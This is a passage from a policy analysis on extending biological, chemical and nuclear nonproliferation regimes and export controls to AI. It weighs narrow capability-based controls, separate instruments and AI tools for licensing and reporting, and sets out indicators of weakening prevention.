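One reply is that the treaties need no extension because the general-purpose criterion already covers weapons made with AI. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production", so the same rule applies whether a scientist found a toxin in a plant or an AI model designed it.

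This reply deals well with the concerns about overstretch and reopening treaty texts, because governments would not have to change any definitions. It is also consistent with Algeria's 2004 request that the Council not weaken or modify the treaty regimes. But it does not answer Nicolini's argument, because the treaties prohibit the weapon and the intention to make one, whereas she wants to control the tools at an earlier stage. A company that trains a powerful biological model for medical research does not violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

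Catch-all controls already apply to an unlisted model if the exporter knows that a customer wants it for a chemical weapons programme. This avoids diluting existing prevention, because officials do not have to list every model and then approve almost all exports.

However, catch-all controls make Kim's problem worse, because they depend almost entirely on what officials and exporters know about the end use and end user.

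### A separate instrument or a narrow extension

Nicolini's other option, a separate Security Council resolution on AI, would leave the wording of Resolution 1540 unchanged. Brazil proposed a similar approach to vocabulary in 2004, when it asked the Council to write about "non-access" to weapons for non-State actors instead of "non-proliferation". It hoped that using new terms for a new problem would avoid arguments about the existing treaties.

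Putting AI controls in separate texts would make it less likely that existing bargains are reopened, and would keep a dispute about chatbots from delaying decisions on nerve agents. It would do much less to prevent overstretch, because the same diplomats would probably negotiate both sets of texts, and in many countries the same few officials would implement both. A ministry that has not finished its action plan under Resolution 1540 would have a second set of forms to complete. Countries that resent being denied AI would also resent it under a separate resolution.

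The most persuasive reply is to extend the regimes only to AI capabilities that substantially help someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Governments would leave out general-purpose models without such capabilities, conventional drones and most military software. A laboratory that wanted an ordinary language model would not need a licence.

A narrow extension meets more of the objections than the other replies do:

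- **Overstretch.** Officials would have far fewer applications to assess, and the three weapon classes would remain the same.
- **The shift to states.** The item would again tell officials something useful. If tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a listed pathogen, they would have a reason for caution whoever the buyer was.
- **Dilution.** A government could refuse most exports of such a model without refusing AI in general.
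- **Legitimacy.** Countries would lose access to very little peaceful technology, especially if developers offered them a version without the dangerous abilities.

There is some evidence that AI helps some users more than others, and with some weapons more than others, which supports a narrow approach. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year of surveys and interviews with experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The experts mostly saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They thought it could speed up people who already had skills and equipment, but novices would still lack laboratory experience. They expected it to be more useful for designing pathogens and chemicals than for making the core of a nuclear bomb.

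Bajema and Zarka recommend strengthening existing nuclear safeguards and export controls to account for AI. Their recommendation is compatible with a modest extension but hardly requires a new regime. The survey is limited because most of the core questions received between 17 and 53 answers, and a majority of respondents came from the United States and its allies. It is also more than a year old. Models have improved so much since September 2025 that governments should repeat the assessment before relying on its account of what novices cannot do.

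A narrow extension would still need agreed capability tests. Officials could require a known company to repeat the tests after significant retraining, but they would not learn about retraining by a secret laboratory. Governments would also have to avoid adding other concerns to the list, since each addition would bring back some of the problems the narrow scope had avoided.

### AI as an aid to the existing regimes

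AI could also help with the overstretch it might cause. Smith and colleagues describe uses in licensing, laboratory oversight and reporting, some of which governments have already adopted.

South Korea's nuclear export-control institute uses a system to help classify the many reactor items that suppliers export. Australia's defence department has a public chatbot that explains export law. Similar tools could check whether an applicant qualifies for a general licence, which lets an exporter make many routine shipments without applying for each one. Officers would have more time for difficult cases.

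In laboratories, software could compare stock records, door logs and equipment readings. If a freezer log showed that someone had taken far more samples than an approved experiment needed, the software could flag the entry for an inspector. The discrepancy would not prove wrongdoing, since the scientist might have repeated a failed test.

The largest gaps are in reporting, but Smith and colleagues found no use of AI for reporting under Resolution 1540 or the Biological Weapons Convention by March 2026. Language models are quite well suited to this work. A model could extract details of laws and laboratories from several ministries' files, flag figures that contradict last year's, and draft a report for an official to check. It could also help a new official learn what a predecessor had reported.

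Smith and colleagues write that public chatbots frequently misclassified products when users gave them a control list and a technical description, because they lost track of conditions and exceptions. Newer models may do better, but the official who signs the licence is still responsible. A tool that cites an exemption that doesn't exist could let a dangerous item through faster than an overworked officer would.

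Better records could also help with the end-user problem. Smith and colleagues suggest a shared digital ledger that would let exporters and authorities see whether anyone had altered an end-user certificate. It would expose tampering during shipment, but not necessarily a front company that gave a false identity at the start, which is the case that worried South Africa.

In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Smith and colleagues consider this largely conceptual, because peaceful and hostile biology often look the same in the data. The convention also has no inspectorate to investigate a suspicious result, and its parties have no agreed procedure for challenging one.

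These tools address only the argument about workload, and could worsen the legitimacy problem if only rich countries could afford them. Smith and colleagues therefore want help with them to be included in the cooperation that states have already promised under the biological convention. For a small ministry, a secure reporting tool and someone to maintain it might do more for prevention than a new obligation to control AI.

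### How to tell whether prevention is weakening

Most of these arguments are predictions that governments could check as they extend the regimes. The table lists which replies help with each problem and what evidence would show that the problem was occurring.

| Argument | Replies that help | Evidence of weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Overstretch | Narrow extension; AI tools that staff can check | Longer delays or fewer inspections for pathogens and nuclear equipment after AI joins the list |
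| Shift to states | Narrow extension, in part | Refusals that follow alliances even when officials have similar evidence about the buyers |
| Dilution | Catch-all controls; narrow extension | More approvals of missiles or other highly sensitive items for buyers whom officials used to refuse |
| Lost legitimacy | General-purpose criterion; narrow extension; shared tools | Governments that cite AI controls when they stop reporting or cut enforcement |
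| Reopened texts | General-purpose criterion; catch-all controls; separate instrument | A narrower definition of related materials, or no new mandate for the 1540 committee in 2032 |

Governments would need to start recording delays, inspections and refusals before they extended controls to AI, to have a baseline for later figures. They would also need to track who was applying, because a fall in refusals could equally mean that officials had become careless or that exporters had learned which sales officials reject and had stopped applying for them.
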